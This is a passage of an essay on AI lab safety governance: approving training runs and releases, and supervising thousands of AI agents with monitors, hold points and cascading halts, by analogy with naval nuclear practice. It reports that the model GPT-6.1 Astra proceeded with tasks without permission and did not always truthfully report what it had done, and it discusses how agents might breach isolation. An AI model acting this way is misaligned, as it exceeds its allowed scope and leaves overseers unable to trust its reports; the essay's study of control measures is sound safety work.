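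The proposed process for approving a training run looks a lot like the one for an experiment plan. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, someone from another team would write a dissent, looking for holes in the safety case and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each reviewer could veto the run. The run's leader would be directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in performance reviews. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, staff would have to start a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

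The last of these is the most useful addition because it ties approval to the reasons for giving it, so approval can lapse during a run even if nobody has broken a limit. The individual vetoes also help, since a reviewer who thinks the run is unsafe can veto it without persuading the others. But OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice, and they cover only reinforcement learning, not releasing a model or using it inside the company.

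thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, and worries about any approach that works through a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That is close to the naval definition of a deviation and would give a lab many more cases to learn from, though it would also need people to read them.

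Releasing a model is less suited to exact rules than approving a training run, because the decision depends heavily on weighing different kinds of results against each other. Rules can still set some minimum requirements. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" level must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

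In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. No published rule seems to have required this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it a decision in the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. Somebody had to decide how large a drop was too large, which is hard to specify before seeing the results. A lab could still require staff to refer any drop in a safety score to senior staff, who would have to give a written reason for releasing the model anyway.

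How well people exercise judgement depends on the conditions they work in. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that AI labs need the rigour of nuclear plants, including backup systems that catch human error, and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson left as a critic of the company, but he had seen those 12 launches more closely than almost anyone. If he is right, a release procedure should probably include a minimum time for reading the test results, which nobody can shorten to meet a launch date.

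### Who the operator is when agents do the work

So far the operator has mostly been a person, but AI models increasingly fill that role. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The company also reported about 30,000 agents working at once on a single platform. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had already described human review of code as the constraint inside the company.

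The duty to stop assumes that someone is present at each step, knows what should happen, notices when it doesn't and stops. If each of those 30,000 agents took one action a minute and a person could judge six actions a minute, the lab would need 5,000 people on watch at all times. If the agents stopped on their own and called for help whenever something was wrong, one mismatch in every 1,000 actions would still produce 30 calls a minute. At five minutes a call, that would keep 150 people constantly busy.

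The agents could be the operators instead. They don't get bored, and they can read a procedure from the page every time. But they would have to stop and report honestly, and recent models have been weak at both. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra would push ahead with a task without asking for permission, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, although it says further training helped.

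Even a perfectly obedient agent couldn't be responsible in Rickover's sense, because nobody can discipline it or refuse it a promotion. It makes more sense to hold accountable whoever starts the agents and sets their limits. That person's job is more like the engineering officer's than the reactor operator's, because it involves supervising others at the controls and answering for what they do. That person should run no more agents than they can account for, which in practice may limit the number of agents more than the supply of chips does.

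Software then has to do the other parts of the operator's job. One program compares what the agents do with their limits, and another halts them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it monitors. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated checks, and people become involved only after those.

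The default matters a great deal at that point. On a submarine, work continues until an operator stops it. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. A distracted or sleeping engineer would then cause an unnecessary pause, which usually does much less harm than continuing a run that should have stopped. But a tired person can acknowledge an alert without reading it. The rule would be stronger if the run could continue only once somebody had written down why it was safe.

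A lab can also require human approval for steps that nobody can undo. The nuclear industry uses hold points, places in a procedure where work must wait for a named person to sign. AI agents might have to wait for a signature before publishing anything outside the lab, changing a firewall, copying weights, starting a large training run or altering the monitor itself. If one action in 10,000 reached a hold point, the 30,000 agents in the example would produce three requests a minute, which fifteen people could handle at five minutes each. Software has to enforce the hold, for example by keeping the necessary password from the agents, because a written instruction would rely on the agent to stop itself.

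Stopping is also harder with many agents than with one. An agent may have handed its work to 50 others before a monitor notices an error, and halting only the first agent leaves the rest building on the faulty work. The procedure has to stop everything that used the faulty result, so the lab needs a record of what each agent passed on and to which agents. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping these records in storage where no one can alter them. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they should be isolated from, which tests whether a halt in one group would contain the problem.

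Even at this scale, a lab can follow an exact procedure for its first response to an incident, but not for restarting the work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. This took weeks for some of the work, and the decisions must have depended largely on people who understood what each job was for.

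If agents do all the monitoring and restarting of training runs, a lab may end up with supervisors who can sign at a hold point but wouldn't recognise a bad request. Engineers have traditionally learned how runs fail by staying up to watch and restart them, just as Rickover's students traced pipes by hand to learn what a wrong reading meant. The lab could have supervisors run some jobs themselves each month, without agents, and diagnose practice faults. This would be slow and would annoy busy people, as Rickover's requalification every two years presumably did.
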